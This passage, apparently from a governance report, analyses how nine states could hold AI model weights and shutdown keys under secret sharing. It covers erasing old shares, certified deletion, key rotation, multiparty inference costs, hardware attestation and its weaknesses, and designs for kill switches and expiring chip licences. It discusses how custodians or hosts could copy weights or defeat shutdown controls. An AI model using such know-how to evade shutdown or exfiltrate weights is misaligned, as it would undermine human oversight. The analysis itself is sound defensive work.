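For a key, redistribution takes almost no more work than enrolment, and it puts the newcomer's share on a different polynomial from the leaver's. The states would have little reason to choose enrolment alone unless they couldn't get everyone to accept a new share.

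### How many custodians must erase their old shares

The independence lemma still applies after redistribution or refresh, so any t surviving old shares can recover the secret. To prevent this, at least n − t + 1 custodians, the size of the smallest blocking set, must erase their old shares. For the nine states, that means at least four of the eight that remain. Desmedt and Jajodia state without proof that erasure by a blocking set is enough. They also require its members to erase the pieces they dealt.

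If all eight states promise to erase their old shares, the scheme stays secure even if up to four break that promise. That margin shrinks if more states leave before the others reissue. After two departures, at least four of the remaining seven must erase, and after three, at least four of the remaining six. After a fourth, the five remaining states have too few shares to redistribute. This is a reason to reissue after every departure rather than wait for several, although each reissue leaves behind another set of old shares that somebody might have kept.

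With a higher threshold, fewer states have to erase their old shares to make the rest useless. Under a 9-of-9 rule, one honest erasure is enough, whereas under a 2-of-9 rule all eight remaining states must erase theirs. But under the 9-of-9 rule, losing even one share makes the secret unrecoverable.

If one custodian can block recovery alone, only that custodian needs to erase their old share. In the developer-and-trustees scheme, the developer holds 12 and the trustees share 26. Suppose trustee 4 leaves and keeps their share. The developer picks a random number, say 9, and adds it to 12 to get 21. It then gives the other three trustees shares of 9 on the line 9 + 2x, which they subtract from their own. Their new shares are 25, 2 and 10, which lie on 17 + 8x, and 21 + 17 is still 38, or 7 modulo 31.

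The old trustee shares still give 26, but that number is useless once the developer has deleted the 12, the 9 and the line it used. The trustees don't need to delete anything. The developer's deletion protects the secret well against someone who steals from the developer later, but not against the developer itself, which could keep the 12 and recover the secret with the help of trustee 4 and one other.

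Erasing a share also means erasing anything that could rebuild it. In the redistribution example, custodian 1 must delete the share, 14, along with the polynomial 14 + 3x + x² and any record of the pieces sent, because three of those pieces are enough to recover the 14. The recipients should delete their pieces too, because three new members could otherwise pool them and rebuild the share after custodian 1 had destroyed it. This gives them no extra power while any three members can recover the secret anyway, but it would matter if the group later raised the threshold.

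### Proving that a share is gone

A custodian can't prove from the data alone that they have deleted an ordinary share. A dishonest custodian can copy the share first and then send the same message an honest one would send while deleting it. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a disk, but they can't tell from this whether another copy of the share exists.

Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) uses this to split an ordinary secret into quantum shares whose destruction a custodian can prove. The custodian deletes a share by measuring it in a way that destroys the useful information, then sends the result to the dealer as a certificate. The dealer checks this certificate against a verification key kept from the start. A custodian who passes the check can no longer extract the useful information,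 even if many other shares later leak.

One construction works for any monotone access structure. The dealer begins with an ordinary secret-sharing scheme, then locks each resulting share so that reading it requires two parts. The custodian holds one part as a quantum state. The dealer splits the other part, which is ordinary data, among all the custodians under the same access structure. An authorised group can pool its ordinary data, unlock its members' shares and recover the secret. If a custodian has destroyed their quantum part, nobody can unlock that custodian's share again.

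Bartusek and Raizes prove that this construction has what they call no-signalling security. The definition covers several attackers, each with too few shares to recover the secret, who can't exchange messages until the deletions are over. Suppose one bloc of five states and another of four hold all the shares in a 6-of-9 scheme. If they provide valid certificates for four shares between them, they learn essentially nothing about the secret, even if they later pool everything they have. The definition has to rule out earlier communication because the two blocs could otherwise recover the secret before deleting anything.

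Adaptive security concerns a single attacker who acquires shares gradually, deletes some when asked and uses what they have learned to choose the next target. The secret must stay hidden as long as the shares acquired but not deleted never form an authorised set. A spy could obtain all nine states' shares over the years and still learn essentially nothing if they never had more than five undeleted at once. This scenario is closer to the danger from former custodians who stay in touch with current ones. Bartusek and Raizes achieve adaptive security with a different construction that works only for thresholds, so it wouldn't cover the developer-and-trustees rule.

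With such shares, a departing state could hand over a certificate and the other eight could keep their shares. The scheme would then be 6-of-8 even if the departed state later changed its mind. This would satisfy Shamir's condition that a departing executive must make the share inaccessible even to themselves. But the leaver has to cooperate. An expelled state can refuse to measure its share, which leaves the others with no proof that the share is gone. A certificate also doesn't help if the leaver has already taken part in recovering the secret and kept a copy of it.

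Custodians of quantum shares would have to preserve quantum states for as long as the secret matters, possibly for decades. They couldn't make backups, because the certificate is meaningful only if the states can't be copied. Bartusek and Raizes's threshold scheme at least avoids the need for entanglement, a fragile link between quantum particles, but the dealer must still keep the verification keys safe and be available to check certificates. A group that already has ordinary shares can't solve its problem by switching to quantum ones, because enough custodians would still have to erase their ordinary shares, and they couldn't prove that they had.

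## What exactly is the secret when the thing shared is a model?

A key is valuable only for what it gives access to, so a group can make an old key and its shares worthless by revoking that access. Model weights are valuable in themselves, so the group cannot make them worthless in the same way. The benefit of removing a custodian therefore depends on what the group chose to share. It can split the weights themselves into shares, encrypt the weights and share only a short wrapping key, or keep the weights in shares permanently and run the model through a joint calculation.

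### Sharing the weights themselves

To share a model file with Shamir's scheme, a dealer can treat each byte as a separate secret, using a form of arithmetic with only 256 numbers. Each share is then as long as the file, which is the minimum for a perfect scheme.

Kimi K3's weights are public, so nobody needs to guard them, but they show how large a current model can be. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about four and a half bits each. For a model of that size and a 6-of-9 scheme, the custodians would have to store and send the following amounts:

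| What the states share | Stored by each state | Stored in total | Sent by five states so that a sixth can open the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1.56 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 7.8 terabytes |
| Pieces of the encrypted weights, plus the key | 260 gigabytes | 2.3 terabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| The wrapping key only | 32 bytes | 288 bytes, plus 1.56 terabytes for each copy of the encrypted file | 160 bytes |

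The middle row uses information dispersal. The 7.8 terabytes in the first row would take 104 minutes to arrive over a ten-gigabit-per-second link, which is slow but bearable for a group that opens the model a few times a year.

The more serious drawback is that somebody has to reassemble the model to run it. Whoever combines six shares gets a complete copy, and nothing in the scheme forces them to delete it.

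In return, the custodians get secrecy that doesn't depend on any cipher. If they encrypted the weights instead, a future attack on the cipher would open every encrypted copy that anyone had kept. This protection matters more for a secret that must last fifty years than for a model that newer ones will probably overtake in two or three years.

### Why a group can't change its weights like a password

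A group can satisfy the independence lemma by drawing a new random key, but random replacement weights wouldn't be a model.

The developer could instead train the model a little further. This would change many of the weights, but most would stay close to their old values, so someone with the old weights could guess a great deal about the new ones. Training a replacement from scratch, with different random starting values, would produce a file with much less in common with the old one, but the old file would still run. The lemma describes how to hide a new secret from a former custodian, but with a model the group also wants to stop that person from using the old one.

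Removing a custodian can therefore fully protect only later models or later checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that a developer saves during training. For a later checkpoint, the protection covers only the improvements made since the custodian left. If a state leaves in March able to recover the March checkpoint, and the remaining members share the June checkpoint only among themselves, the state misses three months of progress but still has everything the model could do in March.

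### Rotating the wrapping key

With a wrapping key, the group can at least change the part that is short and random. Replacing such a key on a schedule or after a departure is called key rotation. In a toy version, the whole model is the number 19, and encryption means adding the key modulo 31. If the key is 7, the encrypted file, or ciphertext, is 26. Five custodians hold 3-of-5 shares of the 7, and custodian 5 leaves. The others then rotate the key:

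1. Three of them recover the 7 and subtract it from 26 to get the model, 19.
2. They draw a new key, 11, and add it to 19 to get a new ciphertext, 30.
3. They share the 11 among the four remaining custodians in a 3-of-4 scheme.
4. They destroy every copy of the old ciphertext, 26, and delete the old key and their shares of it.

Suppose custodian 5 finds two accomplices who kept their old shares. Together they can recover the 7. If they apply it to the new ciphertext, they get 30 − 7 = 23, which is wrong. If they have a copy of the old ciphertext, they get 26 − 7 = 19, which is exactly the model the others are still using. The possible cases are:

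| What the departed group has | Can it get the weights? |
|---|---|
| The old key and the new ciphertext | no |
| The old ciphertext and too few old shares | no |
| The old key and one copy of the old ciphertext | yes |
| A decrypted copy | yes, without any key |

In this toy cipher, anyone who knows both 19 and 30 can work out the new key, 11. Standard ciphers are designed to prevent that, so a departed group that has the old weights can't use them to find the key to a later checkpoint. Giving each checkpoint its own key is still wise, because a leaked key then decrypts only one checkpoint.

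### The ciphertext counts as a share

A departed group needs both the old key and a copy of the old ciphertext to recover the model. The ciphertext is therefore part of every authorised set, like the developer's random number in the developer-and-trustees scheme. The remaining custodians can make the old material useless by either destroying every copy of the old ciphertext or erasing enough old key shares to leave fewer than t.

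Whether the remaining states can rely on destroying the old ciphertext depends on who has held copies of it. If all nine states keep a backup, a state that leaves takes one along. The other eight can't destroy that copy, so at least four of them must erase their old key shares. But if four states do that, rotating the wrapping key gives no more protection against the leaver's backup than keeping the same key and redistributing it.

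Rotation is useful when the departed state never had the encrypted file. If the group has destroyed every copy encrypted under the old key, it doesn't matter if several states secretly kept their old key shares or somebody wrote down the key during an earlier opening. Drafters who want rotation to work should keep the file away from the custodians and in as few places as possible. But if there is only one store, whoever runs it can veto everyone else by deleting the file, and a fire there could destroy it.

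The file is easier to control than the key because it is much larger. A person can copy a 32-byte key onto a slip of paper. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes almost 35 hours, which gives a security team some chance of noticing.

Companies often encrypt the key that protects their data under a second key, and when they rotate, they change only the second. This means rewriting 32 bytes instead of 1.56 terabytes, but anyone who has learned the underlying key can still open the current file. Re-encrypting the whole file takes only 26 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

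The other shortcut avoids exposing the weights during the rotation by adding a second layer of encryption on top of the old one. In the toy example, the custodians add 11 to the old ciphertext, 26, and get 37, which is 6 modulo 31. To recover the weights, they subtract both keys: 6 − 11 − 7 = −12, which is 19 modulo 31. But they can't erase their shares of the old key, because they still need it to remove the inner layer. All the protection against the leaver comes from destroying the copies that have only one layer.

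### Running a model without assembling it

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from secret-shared data while each sees only its own shares. For a language model, the parties hold shares of the weights, so none of them has the whole model. The user sends each party a share of the prompt and combines the shares of the answer that they return.

As with Shamir's shares, adding is easy, but multiplying a secret weight by a secret input takes more work. A common method uses three random numbers that a dealer prepares in advance, a, b and their product c. Cryptographers call these a Beaver triple, after Donald Beaver. Suppose two parties want to multiply the weight 7 by the input 4. They use the simplest kind of sharing, in which the two shares add up to the secret modulo 31:

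| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum (modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 18 | 20 | 7 |
| Input | 9 | 26 | 4 |
| a | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| b | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| c = a × b | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| Share of the result | 15 | 13 | 28 |

The parties first reveal the weight minus a, which is −5, or 26 modulo 31, and the input minus b, which is −16, or 15. These numbers reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because a and b are random and neither party knows them. Each party then takes its share of c, adds 26 times its share of b and adds 15 times its share of a. Party 1 also adds 26 × 15. Party 1 gets 573, which is 15 modulo 31, and party 2 gets 571, which is 13. The two results add up to 28, the product of 7 and 4.

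The parties need fresh random numbers to mask the hidden values in every multiplication. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) explains that if two values have the same mask, subtracting their public masked versions reveals the difference between the values.

A neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, which the parties can carry out on whole tables of numbers at once. Other steps come between these, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Neither party can tell from its own share whether the hidden total is negative, so they need another protocol to find out without revealing the total.

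Fractions cause a similar problem. A system might store 1.5 and 0.75 as 12 and 6, eight times their real values. The product of the stored numbers is 72, which is 64 times the true answer, so the parties must divide by eight to restore the scale. They can't just divide their own shares and round, because the shares may have wrapped round the modulus.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and related networks under cryptographic protection. According to the review, multiplying large tables of numbers takes most of the effort on an ordinary computer, but under encryption or secret sharing, the steps between those multiplications take most of it. To run faster, 40 of the 62 systems replace those steps with rougher approximations. Only seven run the original model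 exactly.

### How long each token takes

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For an unprotected model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues put the time per token at tens of milliseconds. They collected published times for protected models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and projected them to larger sizes:

| System | Measured at 7–13 billion | Projected at 70 billion | Projected at 405 billion |
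|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

At PUMA's projected speed for 70 billion parameters, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. SIGMA looks much faster, but its times leave out the time the dealer spends preparing one-time random material. At 70 billion parameters, that material would be about 1.4 terabytes per token, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

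The rows show orders of magnitude and don't rank the systems, which make different assumptions about hardware, networks and trust. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems had directly comparable published results. Even figures for the same system differ. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, reports that PUMA took about five minutes per token, while Das and colleagues use the time for the second token of an answer, which leaves out the time PUMA needs to process the prompt.

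The fastest recent measurements for a model of this size come from FuseFSS, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026. Running LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on two servers with one graphics processor each, it took 6.2 seconds to produce one new token from a text of 16 tokens and 10.6 seconds from a text of 64. The system uses function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function, rather than a number, between the parties. The parties reveal a masked input, and each evaluates its part of the function on it to get a share of the result.

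These times are less encouraging for custodians for two reasons. Each run used up between 83 and 160 gigabytes of prepared material, so 500 tokens at the upper rate would use up 80 terabytes. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's text. Ma and colleagues say their method works with secret weights too, but multiplying by those weights would then require the extra step in the example above.

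Models under this kind of protection have also stopped growing. The largest conventional model in the review of 62 systems had 13 billion parameters, a size SIGMA reached in 2024. One system ran a 70-billion-parameter model in 2025 or 2026, but it encrypted only part of the calculation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as SIGMA's model.

Kimi K3 would pose a further difficulty because the parameters it uses depend on the prompt. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Parties who could see which experts were selected would learn something about the prompt. The simplest way to hide the selection is to run every expert for every token, which would lose most of the reduction in computation.

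Storage also grows, because systems of this kind commonly hold each weight as a 64-bit number to give the arithmetic room for fractions. One share of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 22.4 terabytes, about fourteen times the size of the published file.

Some methods need fewer resources because they don't use cryptography, such as splitting a network into pieces or shuffling its internal values. Das and colleagues report that severe attacks on these methods appeared in 2026. Some recovered the weights from shuffled models, and others reconstructed users' inputs from the values that pass between the pieces. These attacks strengthen the doubt that Martic and colleagues raised about model splitting in 2018.

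### Nine parties instead of two

Most of these systems have two or three parties, and their security depends on those parties not pooling what they hold. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that this is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place, perhaps run by a single provider. Its tests therefore include long-distance connections, where a round trip takes 70 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 milliseconds on a local network. Nine states that distrust one another would have to accept the longer delay in each of the many rounds of messages that every token requires. They would also need high bandwidth. Das and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, sending the data alone over a link of 100 megabits a second would take 24 to 77 minutes per token.

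Distrust among the parties also adds overhead. In 55 of the 62 systems, the designers assumed that every party follows the instructions and merely tries to learn more than it should. Only four withstand a party that cheats.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests of neural-network inference with larger groups of 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties. It uses packed secret sharing, which hides several secrets at different points of one polynomial so that the parties can process them together. This saves work but reduces availability, because recovery needs more shares. If five shares must still reveal nothing and each polynomial holds two secrets, recovery takes seven shares instead of six.

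With Shamir's scheme, calculating with the shares may also take more parties than recovering the secret. In a t-of-n scheme, the shares of a weight and of an input lie on polynomials of degree t − 1. If each party multiplies its two shares, the products lie on a polynomial of degree 2t − 2, so the parties need 2t − 1 of them to produce ordinary shares of the result. A threshold of six would therefore require eleven parties, but there are only nine states.

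| Scheme among nine states | States needed to recover the weights | States needed to multiply this way |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | 4 | 7 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 9 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 11 |

Under the 5-of-9 scheme, a single silent departure would stop the model from running. Any five of the remaining eight could still reassemble it, and they might be tempted to, although the arrangement was meant to prevent that. Under a 4-of-9 scheme, the model would keep running after two departures. The states could also keep the 6-of-9 scheme and use Beaver triples, which let six parties carry out each multiplication, but they would have to get the triples from a dealer or produce them through a slower joint protocol.

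A custodian who leaves a joint computation still has a working share of the weights, but resharing protects the model better than it would if the group reassembled it for every use. With reassembly, a departing member may have kept a complete copy, which the others cannot affect by erasing their old shares. If nobody has ever had the complete weights, redistributing the shares and erasing enough of the old ones makes the departed member's share useless. The exception is a developer who trained the model and dealt the shares, and so has had the complete weights, unless the parties also trained it jointly.

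### After decryption

At present, a group that wants to run a large model at normal speed has to decrypt it. Six states send their shares of the wrapping key to a server, which decrypts the file and loads the weights through its main memory onto the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. In the smallest configuration Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, each of the 64 accelerators would hold about 24 gigabytes of the weights. Once the weights are in memory, anyone who can read that memory can copy them without any shares of the key.

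Once a model is decrypted, the shares also stop giving the custodians any control over its use. The model can stay in memory for weeks and answer millions of requests. If a state withdraws its consent on the second day, the model keeps running, because nobody needs that state's share again until the next restart. Forethought's plan would put half of the computing capacity in the United States. Decrypting the model there would give the host an opportunity to copy it, which the shares were supposed to prevent.

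Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, citing an industry consortium, defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a chip, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from other software on the same computer, including software its owner controls. The environment must also support attestation, meaning the hardware can produce signed evidence of what is running inside.

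The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration that the institute built with Mithril Security, a start-up that specialises in such environments. In its scenario, the owner of a powerful model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers but mustn't get the weights. The developers packaged the model inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The owner gets an off-switch that the borrower can't remove and reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model.

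The institute suggested that the United States could lease models to allies this way, but cautioned that the demonstration wasn't necessarily ready for use, because ordinary processors were slow and the developers still had to address certain hardware attacks.

### Releasing a key only to approved machines

More recent designs cover accelerators too. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how it works. The manifest is a document that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved software, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. The model's builder and the party that runs the key-release service,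 or broker, both sign the manifest. Siddique calls the party running the broker the custodian, although it controls a whole key instead of a share.

The release of a key then goes as follows:

1. The protected machine asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a random challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The machine generates a temporary pair of encryption keys. Its hardware signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement of the running software and the temporary public key.
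3. The broker checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. They also can't pass off another machine's valid statement as their own, because the temporary key ensures that only the machine that made the statement can read the reply.

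NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar sequence for its own hardware. The model provider signs the software image and writes the release policy, and the data centre operator launches the protected machine. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the weights must stay encrypted outside that machine, and that the system must refuse to release the key if any of the evidence doesn't match.

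Siddique tested the manifest's decision step with a small public example. The broker released the key when the software had the approved measurement and refused when the measurement was different. This tested the logic but not the protection, because the hardware evidence was made up and the key was a placeholder. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 checks, all on synthetic certificates, and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics processors.

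The manifest also covers what happens when someone withdraws consent. A machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This resembles the licences that some researchers propose for AI chips. Wiping the key isn't enough, because the decrypted weights are also in memory. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that a change of status in the software doesn't prove that a machine has cleared its memory.

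Nine states could combine this with secret sharing by running nine brokers, each with one share of the wrapping key. A protected machine would have to satisfy six of the brokers and would then assemble the key inside its isolated memory, where no official could see it. The states could also rotate the key there, so nobody would see the weights during re-encryption. If one state left, its broker would stop responding and the other eight would continue with a 6-of-8 scheme.

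This protects the weights while the model is running, but it doesn't make a departed state's share useless. A broker checks evidence only because its operator wants it to. A state that has left can take its share out of the broker and give it to anyone, and six such shares would recover the wrapping key on an ordinary computer. Anyone with that key and a copy of the ciphertext could decrypt the model without attestation.

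### What approved hardware can't guarantee

An approved measurement shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Siddique notes that if the states approve a program that can export the weights, it can still export them while running inside the protected machine. Someone has to read the code before putting its measurement on the list.

Attestation also doesn't settle what may leave the machine during ordinary use. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another from its answers, and it doesn't require the weights. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, treats permission to release sensitive information about a model as a separate question, even after the hardware has passed its checks. A joint computation on shares has the same gap. A state that expects to leave could spend its last months collecting answers, and no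 later change to the shares would affect what it had learned.

The hardware is a further weakness. Each chip signs its evidence with a private key, and Pogorelec reports that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. An attacker who extracts this key can produce valid evidence on an unprotected computer, and a broker can't detect this from the signature. Such attacks need physical access, which the state that hosts a data centre has for as long as it needs.

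All six brokers check the same evidence, so a single extracted signing key could deceive every one of them until the manufacturer revoked it. A manufacturer could also deceive them all by signing false evidence under a government's orders. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a treaty that used their chips to guard against American defection would depend on the United States not giving such an order.

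## Do the same results hold for shutdown keys?

Once a group has decrypted a model and started it, shares of the wrapping key give the custodians no further control. A state that wants to be able to stop the model needs some other power. The theorems about removing custodians apply to a shutdown key as they do to any secret, but the consequences can be reversed. If too few custodians remain to decrypt a model, it stays locked, whereas if too few remain to shut one down, it keeps running. Much depends on which of four designs the custodians have chosen:

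| Design | What stops the system | What happens if every custodian falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual switches | Any one custodian acts | It keeps running |
| Stop quorum | Enough custodians act together | It keeps running |
| Renewal quorum | Enough custodians withhold permission to continue | It stops when the current permission runs out |
| Key destruction | Enough custodians destroy their shares of a key that the system needs | It stops when it next needs the key, but could start again |

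### A switch for every state

Under Forethought's plan, the project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding members could access. Like the divided weights, the switches are meant to guard against American defection. The plan doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. If all nine had to act together, the United States could block a shutdown by refusing, so the switches wouldn't guard against its defection. The simplest reading is a 1-of-9 rule, under which any one state could stop the system.

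In a 1-of-9 scheme, every share is the secret itself. If all nine states know the same stop code, a state that leaves silently can still shut down every data centre. Publishing the code would give everyone else that power too, so the other eight must change it. If each state has its own code, the data centres only have to stop accepting the departing state's code.

A shutdown switch also has to work when somebody uses it, and the state that hosts a data centre can disconnect the switch's wiring. Cutting the data centre's electricity may also fail. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise policy proposals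 for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would stop it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give one official the power to order a shutdown. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Because the Secretary would only have to consult these two officials, neither could block an order. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the current session ended.

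### Stopping a system by refusing

Where a system can run only with a quorum's consent, a blocking set can stop it by doing nothing. Cryptographers call the list of all blocking sets the dual access structure. Martí-Farré and Padró, in *On Secret Sharing Schemes, Matroids and Polymatroids*, define it as follows, where P is the set of all custodians and Γ is the list of authorised sets:

Γ* = {A ⊆ P : P − A ∉ Γ}

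A group belongs to the dual if everyone outside it, working together, can't recover the secret. The dual of a t-of-n scheme is (n − t + 1)-of-n, so the dual of 6-of-9 is 4-of-9. If the nine states split into those who want to run the system and those who refuse, either at least six want to run it and can, or at least four refuse and can block it.

Removing a custodian has opposite effects on the two lists. Write Γ\Z for the restriction after the custodians in Z leave silently, and Γ/Z for the contraction after they publish their shares. Martí-Farré and Padró give the rule:

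(Γ\Z)* = Γ*/Z and (Γ/Z)* = Γ*\Z

A custodian who leaves silently has the same effect as a member who refuses. As in a contraction, a remaining group can block after the departure exactly when it could have blocked together with the leaver before. If the leaver publishes its share instead, anyone who wants to run the system can use it, so a remaining group can block only if it could already block without the leaver.

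In the 6-of-9 scheme, four states can block. If one state leaves silently, three of the remaining eight can block, because the absent state counts as the fourth refusal. This shifts power towards those who want to stop the system. If the departing state publishes its share instead, blocking still takes four states, but only eight remain, so power shifts towards those who want to run the system.

The rule also covers arrangements that aren't simple thresholds. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs two members of an American control team and two of a Russian one. If each team has three members, any two members of the same team can block the action. If one American leaves silently, either of the other two can block it alone. If the American publishes their share instead, blocking takes both of the other Americans or two Russians.

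The lower figures assume that the departed state stays out. Suppose one state has left the 6-of-9 scheme silently, and five of the remaining eight want to run the system while three refuse. The five are one share short, and the departed state can supply it, so a state that is no longer a member decides whether the system runs. Opponents need four members to be certain of blocking it, the same number as if the departed state's share were public.

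### A separate stop key

Withholding consent stops the system only if it needs consent to keep running. Otherwise, the states could share a separate stop key that makes the data centres shut down when they receive it. To let the groups that could block by refusing recover this key, the dealer needs a scheme for the dual. For the nine states, that is an ordinary 4-of-9 scheme. For the developer and four trustees, the minimal blocking sets are the developer alone and any three trustees. The dealer can give the developer the stop key itself, say 7, and the trustees 3-of-4 shares of it, such as 14, 25, 9 and 28.

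This needs no extra storage when the scheme is linear. Csirmaz (2019) explains in *Secret sharing and duality* that any linear scheme yields one for the dual access structure with shares of the same size. When Csirmaz wrote, it was still an open problem whether the smallest possible shares for an access structure and its dual are always the same size when schemes need not be linear. The paper gives a partial answer for schemes that may fail or leak to a negligible extent. Among these, an access structure with 174 custodians has an ideal scheme, but its dual needs larger shares.

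A departing state now has two shares to deal with, one of the key that permits running and one of the stop key. What it does with them decides what happens when the remaining states disagree:

| What the leaver does | Needed to run | Needed to stop | If five want to run and three want to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent about both | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | Neither side can act |
| Publishes only the stop share | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | The three can stop it |
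| Publishes only the run share | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | The five can run it |
| Publishes both | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | Each side can act against the other |

To keep the two powers matched, the departing custodian must publish one share and keep the other secret. A standard exit procedure that treats both shares the same way would produce either a deadlock or a contest. In a deadlock, a system that is already running keeps running.

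Old shares of a stop key are also a risk, because four states that had left silently would have enough of them to shut the project down from outside. But the remaining members can replace a stop key, which they can't do with a trained model. Once they install a new key in the data centres, the old one stops working.

A state that opposes a shutdown could also sabotage it by contributing a false share. The others would recover the wrong key and might not find out until the data centre failed to stop. Simmons argues that people who use a shared secret at a distance, for example to enable a missile's warhead before launch, need immediate confirmation that they have recovered it correctly. Confirming the key generally takes one share more than the threshold, so five states would have to contribute shares instead of four.

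### Licences that run out

A shutdown order has to reach the machines. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, which their holders may have shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore proposes chips that stop unless someone keeps permitting them to run. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. Permission works as follows:

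1. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, or nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

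The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a similar scheme in which a chip stops or slows severely once it has used up its licensed amount of computation.

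Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but recommends that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the keys, so that one theft can't unlock everything. If the nine states adopted a 6-of-9 rule, any four could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If four states left silently, the remaining five couldn't renew any licences, and the chips would stop even if all five wanted them to keep running.

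Officials couldn't sign these licences by hand. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, and two licences a day for each block. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each state would have to run a server that signs automatically until someone stops it. If an official disappeared, the server would keep signing, and the design would lose its main advantage over a stop quorum. To keep that advantage, each server would have to require regular confirmation from a person.

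### Why permission differs from knowledge

A share of a decryption key is information, so anyone with six shares from the 6-of-9 scheme can use them on any computer at any time, and the other custodians can't take that ability away. A signature on a licence only gives permission, and it has an effect because a device checks it. The device can therefore stop accepting a custodian's signature even though the custodian still has the signing key.

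Commercial software already works this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that an AI agent needs for its task, so any password the agent still has no longer works.

Suppose each of the nine states has its own signing key, and each chip stores a list of the nine public keys and runs if any six states sign. To drop a state, the others remove its public key from the list. Nobody needs new shares or has to erase anything. An updated chip needs signatures from six of the remaining eight states, so five of them can't run it with the departed state's help. The states can raise the threshold as easily as lower it. The independence lemma doesn't prevent this, because it concerns groups that can recover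 a common secret, and here there isn't one.

A device can also give a minority an active veto. For example, it could obey a stop order from any four states even while a licence that six states signed earlier is still valid. With ordinary shares, an active veto needs a device to enforce it, because an authorised group can otherwise ignore the objectors. *Secret Sharing Schemes with Veto Capabilities* (Blundo, De Santis and colleagues, 1994) studies schemes in which certain minorities can forbid everyone else from recovering a secret.

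The nine states could instead hold shares of one signing key and produce a single joint signature. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Separate signatures and a list | One shared signing key |
|---|---|---|
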